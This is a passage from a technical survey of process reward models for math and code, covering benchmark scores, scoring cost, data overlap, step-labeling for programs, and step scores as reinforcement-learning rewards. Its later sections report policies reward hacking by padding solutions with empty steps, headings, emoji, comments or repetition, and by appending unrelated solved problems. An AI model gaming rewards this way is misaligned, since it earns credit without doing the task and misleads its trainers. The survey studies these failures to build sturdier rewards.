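| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 73.6 | Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |
| GPRM-4B | 74.3 | Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 77.8 | GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GenPRM-7B, eight checks per step | 80.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |

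The top scores of trained PRMs have risen little since January 2025. GenPRM has the highest score here, 80.5, but that is only 2.2 points above Qwen's older 72-billion-parameter model, and GenPRM wrote eight checks of every step to reach it. Small general models have improved much more. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B matches Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B without any training on step labels.

The older o1-mini has the highest score in the two tables, but its 3.5-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash probably doesn't mean that it judges better. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 58.0 in the earlier comparison and 52.6 in the later one, so the test conditions alone can shift a score by more than that lead.

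Training a PRM helps most when the alternative is a general model that answers quickly. Training by Gadetsky and colleagues, for example, raised F1 by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench compared with using the same model as a judge. The advantage can disappear when the general model runs in thinking mode. GPRM-4B and GPRM-14B, which were trained from Qwen3 models, score within a point of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B in that mode. The studies used different prompts and possibly different versions of the 4B model, but the similar scores suggest that the main reason to use a dedicated PRM is now its lower cost.

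### The cost of scoring a step

A PRM that scores steps directly, such as Qwen's, reads a solution once and returns a score for every step. A judge or generative PRM also writes out its reasoning, and some generative PRMs reread the solution for each step.

To compare computation, suppose a problem and its seven-step solution total 700 tokens, and a 14-billion-parameter judge writes a 3,000-token reply. In the study, GPRM-4B used 19,253 input and output tokens per problem. That is roughly 1,400 tokens per step if solutions average 13.4 steps, as in PRMBench, or 2,700 if they average 7.1, as in ProcessBench. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

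| Method | Tokens per step | Computation per step (7B direct PRM = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct PRM, 7B | 100 | 1 |
| Direct PRM, 72B | 100 | 10 |
| Judge with thinking, 14B | 530 | 11 |
| GPRM-4B | 1,400–2,700 | 8–15 |

These estimates are of computation, not price. They understate the difference in time, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. GPRM-4B took 17.8 seconds per problem on eight H20 processors.

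The difference matters most at high volume. To score 64 solutions to each of 1,000 problems, a direct PRM would process about 45 million tokens. The judge would process the same tokens and also generate 192 million more. Search and reinforcement learning also need scores quickly, since the policy may have to wait for them. For these uses, a small direct PRM is worth having even if it misses more errors.

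Solutions are also easier to rank with a direct PRM's scores. A judge that only identifies the first error will often find no error in several of the 64 solutions, which leaves them tied.

A strong general model is usually the better choice for a few hundred solutions, where the extra computation is manageable, or for labels that will train another model, where labeling mistakes would carry over. A general model is also safer outside mathematics. On LSR-Ben's science and logic problems, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM had an average F1 of 37.4, less than half its ProcessBench score. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 63.8 with thinking turned off.

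When there are many solutions to score, Liu and colleagues suggest combining checks that need little computation with checks that need more. If a 7-billion-parameter PRM scores every solution and 10% of them go on to the 14-billion-parameter judge, the total computation is about a fifth of what the judge would need to check them all.

In this arrangement, errors that the PRM confidently accepts never reach the judge. On LSR-Ben's flawed solutions, the four best PRMs missed the first error 53% of the time on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models. The general models more often flagged a correct step before the real error (29% against 23%). Sending the judge a random sample of accepted solutions, as well as the doubtful ones, would therefore help.

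### Overlap between training data and tests

Math-Shepherd's dataset, PRM800K and SHARP all draw on GSM8K or MATH, as do two of ProcessBench's four parts. Even if no test problem appears in the training data, a PRM may do better on these two parts because their problems resemble the ones it was trained on. Scores on the other two parts, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, are a better guide to how a PRM handles unfamiliar mathematics.

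Zhang and colleagues removed test problems from PRM800K before training on it, and anyone who downloads the original dataset should do the same. Even then, the base model may have seen the problems or their solutions during its earlier training.

A PRM can also score higher on a test that resembles its training data. In the GPRM study, GPRM-4B and GenPRM-7B both scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, but GPRM-4B led by 73.9 to 67.4 on PRMBench. The first stage of GPRM's training may explain more of this lead than the second, because it used mistakes that a language model had inserted into solutions on request, like those in PRMBench. The second stage used PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, but added only one point.

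The choice of threshold can also favor a model. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) follows ProcessBench in tuning the threshold on the GSM8K part, which also counts toward the average. For three models, it also uses that part to tune how scores are turned into verdicts. For PRMs that needed a threshold on LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues instead tuned it on 40 examples per subject that they left out of the test.

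### Differing step formats

For its PRM, Qwen recommends splitting solutions into steps at blank lines and adding a special token after each step. Each step's score is the probability that the model classifies this token as positive. Skywork's example code splits at every line break instead.

The instructions include a problem that asks how many more pink than white lawn flamingos there are after neighbors put out 18 pink ones, repaint a third of them white, and add 18 more pink ones. The answer is 24, but the sample solution gets 30 because it doesn't subtract the repainted flamingos from the pink total. The PRM scores the solution's four steps 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00, which correctly places the error at step 2. If single line breaks had separated the steps and the user had split only at blank lines, the PRM would have returned one score for the whole solution, which wouldn't show which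 step was wrong.

The number of steps also affects the product of the scores. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.60 when a text is split into ten steps and 0.36 when the same text is split into twenty. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, is 0.95 in both cases.

In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) tested seven reward models on sets of 32 solutions. He deleted one step from a solution, replaced another solution in the set with the shortened version, and checked whether the reward model's choice changed. For all seven models, the choice changed more often when step scores were combined by their product than by their geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the difference was only one or two points and could be due to chance.

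Without any deletions, the Qwen PRM chose different solutions under the product and geometric mean rules for 216 of 500 MATH problems. The product led to 372 right answers and the geometric mean to 369, so the choice of rule affects which reasoning a user sees more than it affects accuracy.

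## Labeling steps in code and in subjects beyond mathematics

Researchers judge a computer program by running unit tests, each of which supplies an input and checks the output, because a program has no single answer to compare with a known one. Rollout labeling works as it does in mathematics, except that a rollout succeeds if the finished program passes every test.

### What counts as a step in a program

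The simplest choice is to treat each line of code as a step, and several teams do this. But a long program can have hundreds of lines, each needing its own rollouts, and a line such as `else:` means little alone. AdaptiveStep groups lines into larger blocks by splitting only where the policy's confidence was low.

*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) treats each function as a step. It prompts the policy to write the main function first and the helper functions after it, each with a short description of its purpose. It also uses the test results of finished programs to clean the rollout labels. Each label gets an adjustable correction. After the PRM trains for one training step on the corrected labels, the method adjusts the corrections to make the PRM's scores for finished programs match the test results.

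OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight programs for each of 131 recent contest problems. FunPRM chose a correct program for 80.9% of the problems, compared with 79.4% for an ORM and 77.1% for a single program. Its lead over the ORM was two problems. With four other policies on a set of 454 problems, the lead was 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points, so the advantage looks real but small.

A step can also be a whole attempt at the program, or part of the plan that a model writes in words before writing any code.

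### Labeling a partial function

*Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) labels individual lines of code. The completer writes up to 20 completions from a line, and the line gets +1 if any of them passes all the tests. A binary search finds the first line from which every completion fails, and that line and all later ones get −1.

Suppose a function must return the largest number in a non-empty list, and a policy writes the four lines below. The first line is wrong, because the function would return 0 for a list of negative numbers. One set of tests contains only [3, 7, 2] and [5], and a stronger set adds [−4, −9]. The results are invented.

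| Line | Completions that pass the weak tests | Completions that pass the strong tests | Label from the strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `best = 0` | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 | +1 |
| 2. `for n in numbers:` | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | +1 |
| 3. `if n > best: best = n` | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | −1 |
| 4. `return best` | Program passes | Program fails | −1 |

With the strong tests, the labels still place the error two lines late. A completion can correct for the error in line 1 by resetting `best` on the next line, or by ignoring the variable and returning `max(numbers)`. Such repairs are easy in code because a later line can overwrite what an earlier one set. With the weak tests, every line gets +1, and more completions would not help.

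### Weak tests and overly strict ones

Later studies have found wrong programs that pass all of a problem's tests, which Dai and colleagues consider improbable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for code reinforcement learning, in which at least one wrong program passed the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks. Because this figure counts tasks, the share of passing programs that are wrong may be much lower. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, based on 101 examples.

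Experiments disagree about how much weak tests harm training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* compared training on a benchmark's original tests with training on a hardened version. After 400 steps, the policy trained on the hardened tests was ahead by only 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) mixed in problems known to have weak tests and found that rewarding wrong programs harmed training. It suggests the policy learned to skip unusual cases or to write slow brute-force programs. A difference in how often wrong programs were rewarded probably explains part of the disagreement.

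Both experiments used outcome rewards. Step labels may be affected more, since a single wrong program that passes its tests can give a positive label to every line it was completed from.

Adding tests can create the opposite error, in which correct programs are rejected. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), generated tests for one problem caught a wrong program but were so slow that most correct programs ran out of time. Other generated tests used inputs that the problem statement ruled out. If tests reject correct programs, every rollout from a sound first line can fail, and the line then gets a negative label.

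Writing good tests is a multi-step task, and *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a PRM for it. The PRM correctly classified 77.1% of human-verified steps as sound or unsound. Calling every step sound would have scored about 57%, judging by the published precision and recall.

### Line labels in reinforcement learning

Dai and colleagues trained two policies of similar size on about 30,000 coding problems. The PRM supplied a reward at the end of every line and served as the starting point for the value function, the part of the training algorithm that estimates the chance of success partway through a program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short Python exercises.

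| Use of the PRM | Qwen2.5-7B: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Doubao-Lite: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (tests only) | 73.8 | 62.4 | 27.5 | 65.1 | 61.9 | 28.2 |
| Value function | 75.4 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 28.2 |
| Line rewards | 76.0 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 70.0 | 62.1 | 28.9 |
| Both | 74.3 | 65.4 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 29.8 |

Using both gave the best result in five of the six columns. On LiveCodeBench's 612 problems, the gains over tests alone were about 16 problems for Qwen and 10 for Doubao-Lite. Most of Qwen's gain came from the value function. Rollout labels suit this use because they already estimate value. The PRM helped with responses longer than 100 tokens but made little difference, or did slight harm, on shorter ones.

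Whether the PRM helped depended on its training data. When it was trained on all the collected data, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9% on LiveCodeBench, below the 28.2% it scored without a PRM. The model reached 29.8% when the PRM was trained only on programs that failed the tests but had an opening that could be completed into a passing program. In these programs, the labels change partway through.

The policy also found ways to collect reward without writing better code. It could add lines that the PRM scored positively, so the team divided each line's reward by the number of lines. It could also pad the program with comments, which are easier to write than correct code, so the team gave comments a label of 0.

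### Scoring plans with the program's results

*CodePRM* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2025) labels the steps of a written plan. A tree search produces many programs from each plan, and a step's label is the average share of hidden tests that its programs pass. If three programs from one step pass 52%, 0% and 10% of the tests, the step gets 0.21. Li and colleagues prefer this to a hard label because a good plan may lead to several programs that each pass over 90% of the tests but never all. In their comparison, these labels raised the share of tests passed but left the share of fully solved problems about the same.

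A PRM trained on the plans alone chose programs about as well as random scores did. A sound plan can lead to faulty code, so the plan may reveal little about what went wrong. The team therefore also shows the PRM the finished program and its results on the public tests.

With 16 candidates per problem from GPT-4o-mini, this PRM solved 54 of 100 introductory problems, compared with 37 for Math-Shepherd's PRM and 38 for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter one. Those two had no access to test results, so the comparison is weak evidence about the labels. CodePRM also needs a finished program before it can score a plan, which is why FunPRM does not count it as a PRM in the usual sense.

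### Replacing the PRM with execution and self-criticism

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Through Execution*, question whether code needs a trained PRM. In their method, outcome-refining process supervision, each step is a complete attempt:

1. The model reasons about a strategy and writes a program.
2. Software runs the program on unit tests and measures its correctness, speed and complexity.
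3. The same model criticizes the attempt in light of these results and gives it a score.
4. A search keeps the attempts with the best combination of self-assigned score and measured results, and the model revises them.

On LBPP, a set of 162 difficult problems, the team compared this method with two trained PRMs, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as the policy. With 100 model calls per problem, the method solved 64.2% of the problems. A PRM trained on 13,644 labels from GPT-4o solved 35.8%, and one trained on 836 human-checked steps solved 42.0%.

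Yu and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for the value of running the code than for their conclusion that trained PRMs are unnecessary here. In a separate test, removing execution cut the method's score from 59.9% to 43.8%, close to the better PRM's score. Both PRMs were also trained on little data compared with PRMs for mathematics.

The largest published gains come from a version that uses the benchmark's own tests during the search. That version solved 63.7% to 88.9% of LBPP, depending on the model, but its scores partly reflect access to the tests used for grading. When the model wrote its own tests, the method beat best-of-N on LBPP for three of five models, tied for one and lost for one. On the easier MBPP, it did worse than best-of-N for all five.

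### Rewarding reasoning only when the program passes

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, reward the reasoning before the code, but only if the code works. (An earlier version of the paper called the method Posterior-GRPO.) The total reward is

R = format + outcome + (process, if outcome = 1)

where the format reward checks the layout, the outcome is 1 if the program passes every test, and the process reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the whole chain of reasoning.

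A 32-billion-parameter model writes a chain of reasoning, an improved version and a deliberately flawed version. The reward model learns from pairs of these, rather than from rollouts, to prefer the better reasoning. On 219 hand-checked pairs from real attempts, it picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with even this weak signal averaged 58.5% across the code benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for training on tests alone and 50.4% before training. The process reward can still distinguish between attempts at a problem when they all pass, which an outcome reward can't do. In one example, the policy trained on tests alone wrote a check for perfect squares that didn't handle negative numbers. The program passed MBPP's basic tests but failed a stricter set.

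The condition on the outcome was necessary. When the team added the process reward to every attempt, that reward rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while the policy's programs stopped improving.

Dai and colleagues did almost the reverse, giving line rewards ten times as much weight when a program failed as when it passed. They wanted guidance on problems where every attempt fails, for which ReCode gives no process reward. They labeled lines by running completions and had closed two loopholes by hand. ReCode's reward model judges only how the reasoning reads, which probably makes it easier to fool, so withholding its reward from failed programs makes more sense.

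### From mathematics to code

In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether a PRM trained on mathematics can choose good programs. They trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code. The table shows averages across the study's four code benchmarks.

| Policy | Majority voting (%) | Mathematics PRM (%) | Code PRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
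| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics PRM did better in eight of the twelve individual comparisons, tied in two and did worse in two. This doesn't show that mathematics is the better training subject, because the mathematics data included PRM800K's human labels, while a language model labeled the code data. The result also seems to conflict with the poor performance of Math-Shepherd's PRM in the CodePRM study. Model size may explain much of this conflict, since a general 72-billion-parameter model has already learned a great deal about code before it is trained on any step labels.

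To see what the PRMs respond to, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly each response engages the weights of a reference model by multiplying each weight by its gradient. Responses that engage the same weights count as similar. Mathematics and code responses chosen by the PRMs had a similarity of 30.95, compared with 26.75 for responses in general. Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs give higher scores to familiar reasoning patterns across subjects, such as passages that rethink an earlier step in one example.

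That could help a PRM transfer, but it could also lead the PRM to reward a style. The measurement can't distinguish between these, because a good PRM picks more correct responses, and those may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do.

### Law, philosophy and the sciences

PRMs trained on mathematics transfer less well to subjects with little calculation. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used these PRMs to weight votes among 16 solutions to each multiple-choice question. Weighting votes with Qwen's mathematics PRM improved on majority voting by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics and 2.9 in physics, but by less than half a point in law, history and philosophy.

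One training set covers 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B generated 84,098 solutions, and Llama-3.1-70B checked each one for its first bad step. Rollouts would have been a poor fit because the questions are multiple-choice, which makes the answers too easy to guess.

The judge received the correct answer and detailed definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps. A step counted as bad if it was wrong, off-topic or too hard to verify. When the researchers checked a sample covering 30 questions, they agreed with 83% of the "all correct" verdicts and 70% of the "contains an error" verdicts. Without the answer and the definitions, the 83% figure fell to 7%, so the judge was rejecting nearly every solution it had previously passed. Because the test removed both at once, it doesn't show which one mattered.

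In law, weighting votes with VersaPRM improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen's PRM. The variety of subjects seems to matter, since a PRM trained on a random mix of subjects beat one trained on the same amount of mathematics alone, and did slightly better even on mathematics questions. But these tests measure only final answers, and nobody with legal training checked whether VersaPRM detects bad legal arguments.

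### Where rollout labeling stops

Drafting a contract has no known answer, unlike a multiple-choice question about contract law. If a completer finished a half-written contract a hundred times, no program could count the successes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, list creative writing, open-ended questions and complex work by AI agents among the tasks that can have several valid outcomes.

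Automatic checks also cover only part of what matters in programming. Tests can show that a program returns the right output, but usually not that it is readable or secure, so a rollout label doesn't measure those qualities even when the tests are excellent.

When a task has no known answer, step labels have to come from people or judge models. VersaPRM's judge also used known answers, which open-ended tasks don't have. Yang and colleagues add that human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty.

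## Using step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

In a best-of-N test, a PRM scores solutions that the policy has already written, but in reinforcement learning its scores also change what the policy writes next. Training therefore steers the policy toward any text that the PRM overrates. The policy can then raise its reward without solving more problems, which is called reward hacking. Dai and colleagues saw a mild form of this when their policy padded programs with comments. In mathematics, reward hacking can ruin a training run within a few dozen updates.

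### Why adding up step scores pays for length

The simplest approach adds the step scores to the outcome reward. For a solution with K steps, training then maximizes the expected value of

α(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) + c × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − β log(π ÷ π₀)

Here sₖ is the PRM's score for step k, and α and c set the weights of the two rewards. In the last term, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the policy and a frozen reference model assign to the solution, so the term penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference. The training algorithm makes each step more or less probable depending on its return, the total reward from that step to the end.

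PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so an extra step can add to the sum but never reduce it. The table uses invented scores with α = 1 and c = 5.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum of step scores | Reward for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, five steps | 0.95 each | 4.75 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Flawed, five steps | 0.5 each | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Flawed, plus ten empty steps | 0.5 for the first five, 0.9 for the rest | 11.5 | 0 | 11.5 |

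An empty step such as "Let us continue" contains no error, so a PRM that penalizes only errors may well give it 0.9. Ten such steps add 9 to the reward, nearly twice the reward for a right answer, and the flawed solution then scores higher than the sound one. Giving the answer more weight only raises the number of empty steps needed. Padding the sound solution would produce an even higher reward, but writing filler is much easier to learn than solving harder problems.

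### A PRM trained on rollout labels as the reward

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a PRM helps when a program can already check the answers. The team produced hard labels for the PRM's training data using Math-Shepherd's method with eight rollouts per step. Qwen2-7B-Instruct generated both the solutions and the rollouts, and the team used only questions that it answered correctly in some but not all of 16 attempts.

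The policy was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, and the PRM started from the same model. The team used the weights from the example above, α = 1 and c = 5, and trained for up to five passes through the data (epochs). The table gives accuracy on MATH, first when the model always picks its most probable next token and then when it samples tokens at random.

| Reward | Most probable text (%) | Random sampling (%) |
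|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Outcome reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Outcome reward and ORM score | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Outcome reward and raw step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Outcome reward and normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| The same, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Outcome reward and step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Outcome reward and step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
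| Outcome reward and step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The ORM made no difference, presumably because it estimates what the program already determines exactly. With raw step scores as rewards, the policy solved fewer than half as many problems after one epoch as it had before training.

When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the policy wrote headings such as "Establish formula" and "Solve" with no mathematics under them, and the PRM scored these between 0.93 and 0.98. The policy then wrote single words and an emoji, which scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so each one still increased the total return. That total was 146.42, which takes well over a hundred steps.

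Gao and colleagues also padded a finished solution themselves, by adding lines such as "Step done." or repeating one of its steps. The padded versions had much higher summed scores. Two common remedies failed. Padding could still raise the total despite a fixed penalty per step, and dividing the scores by the number of steps eventually gave higher scores to a solution that repeated its last sentence over and over.

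### Clip, Delta and the telescoping sum

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

rₖ = min(sₖ − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.5 gets −0.3. Ten empty steps then add nothing, and the sum of the step rewards cannot exceed zero, however many steps there are.

Delta pays the difference between neighboring scores:

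rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1

rₖ = sₖ for k = K − 1

rₖ = 0 for k = K

The final step gets no process reward because the outcome reward already covers it. Adding up the rest gives

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s₁

Every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores all cancel out. The solution's total reward is αs₁ plus the outcome reward. Since s₁ is at most 1, the total can't exceed α + c, however many steps the policy writes. In the example, the flawed solution's process reward is 0.5 with or without the ten empty steps.

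The same cancellation occurs from any later step. The return from step k is αsₖ plus the outcome reward, so a step gets credit for its own score and the final result but not for the scores of later steps.

Delta doesn't remove every bad incentive. An empty step that scores 0.9 still adds more to the return than a difficult but necessary step, which may score only 0.6. Applying Clip first changes the return to α × min(sₖ − η, 0) plus the outcome reward, so differences between scores above the threshold η no longer affect it. This may be why the combination did best when the model wrote its most probable text, although Clip alone was slightly ahead under random sampling.

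The improvement over the outcome reward alone was only 0.86 percentage points, or 43 of MATH's 5,000 test problems. The team repeated the comparison with five more Qwen models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Across all six, the change ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points for the most probable text and from +0.4 to +1.8 for randomly sampled text. The corrections made a harmful reward slightly useful, but most of the progress came from checking final answers.

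### Crediting the worst step instead of the sum

DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts in developing its reasoning model R1. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame adding up step scores. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score, as researchers often do in best-of-N. They trained their PRM on PRM800K's human labels, so the experiment tests how to use step scores, not whether automatic labels are good enough.

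In PURE, the return of a step is the lowest score from that step onward, up to and including the worst step in the solution. Steps after the worst one get a return of 0. The team approximates this rule by reweighting the scores and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

rᵢ = sᵢ × exp(−sᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ ÷ T), with T = 0.1

PURE's PRM can give negative scores. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.5. Their plain sum is 1.2, and adding ten empty steps that each score 0.9 would raise it to 10.2. The reweighted total is about −0.5 in both cases, because PURE puts nearly all the weight on the lowest-scoring step.

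With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, training on the plain sum collapsed after about 25 policy updates. After 80 updates, average accuracy on five test sets had fallen from 39.5% to around 30%. One of the training solutions suggests why. It began with three planning steps, followed by six steps of work that contained mistakes. The sum made the planning more probable and the faulty work less probable, which teaches a policy to plan without solving anything. The minimum made every step less probable, with the largest drop at the first mistake.

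Using the minimum step score as the reward kept training stable until about step 270. Then the PRM's rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, because the policy had started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM can score a harmless first line highly because that score doesn't depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, but a response with almost no content has no bad step to lower its reward.

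Cheng and colleagues largely prevented this by supplying known answers for about 800 of their 8,000 training problems. The table gives average accuracy on the five test sets.

| Policy | Before training | Outcome reward, all answers known | Step scores only | Step scores, 10% of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
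| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The mixed reward did best with all three policies, and the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to match the outcome reward's accuracy on MATH. The largest gain, from 48.3 to 53.3, is less reliable than it looks because AMC 2023, a set of 40 contest problems, accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points. The average gain on the other four sets is 0.6 points. The gains for the other two policies are smaller but more evenly spread across the sets. The team also reported each run's best saved checkpoint, which tends to inflate the results.

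Checking responses against known answers doesn't prevent every failure. In another run, the team doubled the weight of the process rewards. At step 361, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that contained the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, the PRM had not learned to penalize repetition, and training collapsed by step 365. When the team tried marking repetitive responses as wrong, the policy produced other forms of repetition that their detector missed.

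### Hacking a PRM that writes out its checks

Rahman and colleagues found three ways in which policies exploited even PRMs that explain their verdicts. They had trained these PRMs on majority votes among a judge model's checks.

Their simplest reward used only the PRM's final judgment of the whole solution. Policies learned to attempt the given problem and then add an unrelated one they could solve. In one case, the policy answered 2.5 instead of 204 to a question about how many minutes a walk takes, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received full reward. Within 50 to 100 training steps, rewards reached their maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The team stopped this with a format rule that allows one marked answer and no text after it.

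A second reward gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. Policies trained with this reward learned to split simple operations into many small steps. One problem took 19 steps early in training and 39 later, with the same answer. If one step is wrong, going from 19 to 39 steps raises the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%. Averaging therefore reduces the incentive to add unnecessary steps but doesn't remove it.

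A third reward divided each step's score of +1 or −1 by the number of steps in the solution, then compared steps across all the solutions to a problem. A correct step earned 0.1 in a ten-step solution but 1 in a one-step solution, so policies wrote the whole solution as a single step.

The verdict-only reward with the format rule produced the 47.4% average that beat training on known answers. The PRM reasoned through every step before its verdict, but the reward did not use step scores. On three of the test sets, a reward that included step scores reached 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone. This reward applied a solution's reward or penalty only to steps whose labels agreed with that reward or penalty, so correct steps in a failed solution were not penalized. Without a penalty on the number of steps, policies exploited this reward too, by writing solutions so long that the PRM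 missed most of the errors.

### Letting the known answer decide

Three newer methods limit what step scores can do when answers are known. All three use Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, so they also test a PRM trained on automatic labels. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of solutions to each problem and gives each solution the weight

(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

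Training makes solutions with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. If two of eight solutions are right, the right ones each get a weight of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every weight is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the problem.

**PROF** uses a PRM's step scores only to choose training examples, and the reward comes from the outcome alone. In *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes, for example, 16 solutions and trains on eight, with right and wrong answers balanced as evenly as possible. PROF keeps the solutions with right answers that have the highest average step scores. For wrong answers, it keeps either the lowest-scoring solutions or a random selection.

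The filter targets solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. For example, one solution to a counterfeit-coin puzzle weighed coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine. Claude, acting as a judge, found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right-answer solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, a modest improvement over the roughly 50% that discarding half at random would remove. Claude found flaws in 6% of the right-answer solutions from the model trained with the filter, compared with 8% for ordinary GRPO.

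**PROGRS** adds step scores to the GRPO weight but scores wrong solutions relative to each other. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compute a process score for each solution, then subtract the average score of the group's wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. In their example, the task is to maximize an expression in four positive numbers, and the policy's solution sets all four equal and gets ¾ instead of about 0.81. The reasoning is otherwise tidy, so its process score is 0.736. The group's wrong solutions average 0.643, so this one gets a bonus of 0.093.

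Suppose that two of eight solutions are right and that the bonus counts in full. The uncorrected score would raise this wrong solution's weight from −0.58 to +0.16, so training would make it more probable. The corrected bonus raises the weight only to −0.48. When every answer in the group is wrong, the corrected scores still rank the attempts, so the policy can still learn from them.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS reached 74.9% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% for training on outcomes with twice as many solutions per problem. Without the subtraction, accuracy fell to 67.8%. A second component, which lowers the process score when neighboring steps get very different scores, added about 3 points on MATH.

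**VeriGate** (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the PRM only when every sampled answer is wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, this was the case for 46% of MATH training problems, and for 40% after one epoch of GRPO. For these problems, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, standardized across the group. When some answers are right and others are wrong, VeriGate is identical to GRPO.

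The paper proves that the weights don't change if the policy shifts or rescales all of a group's summed scores equally, for instance by adopting a style that the PRM scores highly. The proof doesn't cover a policy that adds steps to its solutions. If a group has two wrong solutions, one with five steps and one with fifteen, and every step scores 0.9, VeriGate would make all five steps of the shorter solution less probable and the first nine steps of the longer one more probable. The gate is the main protection against padding, since the PRM has no influence on a problem when at least one sampled answer is right.

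The table compares average accuracy in the three studies, each of which used its own five or six test sets. "Unrestricted" means the team added average step scores to the reward (PROF), left out the subtraction (PROGRS) or trained on step scores alone (VeriGate).

| Method | Policy | Outcome reward only | With the method | Unrestricted step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 40.2 | 35.3 |
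| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 47.3 |
| PROF | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6 | 25.4 | 15.7 |
| PROGRS | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.5 | 35.6 | 32.2 |
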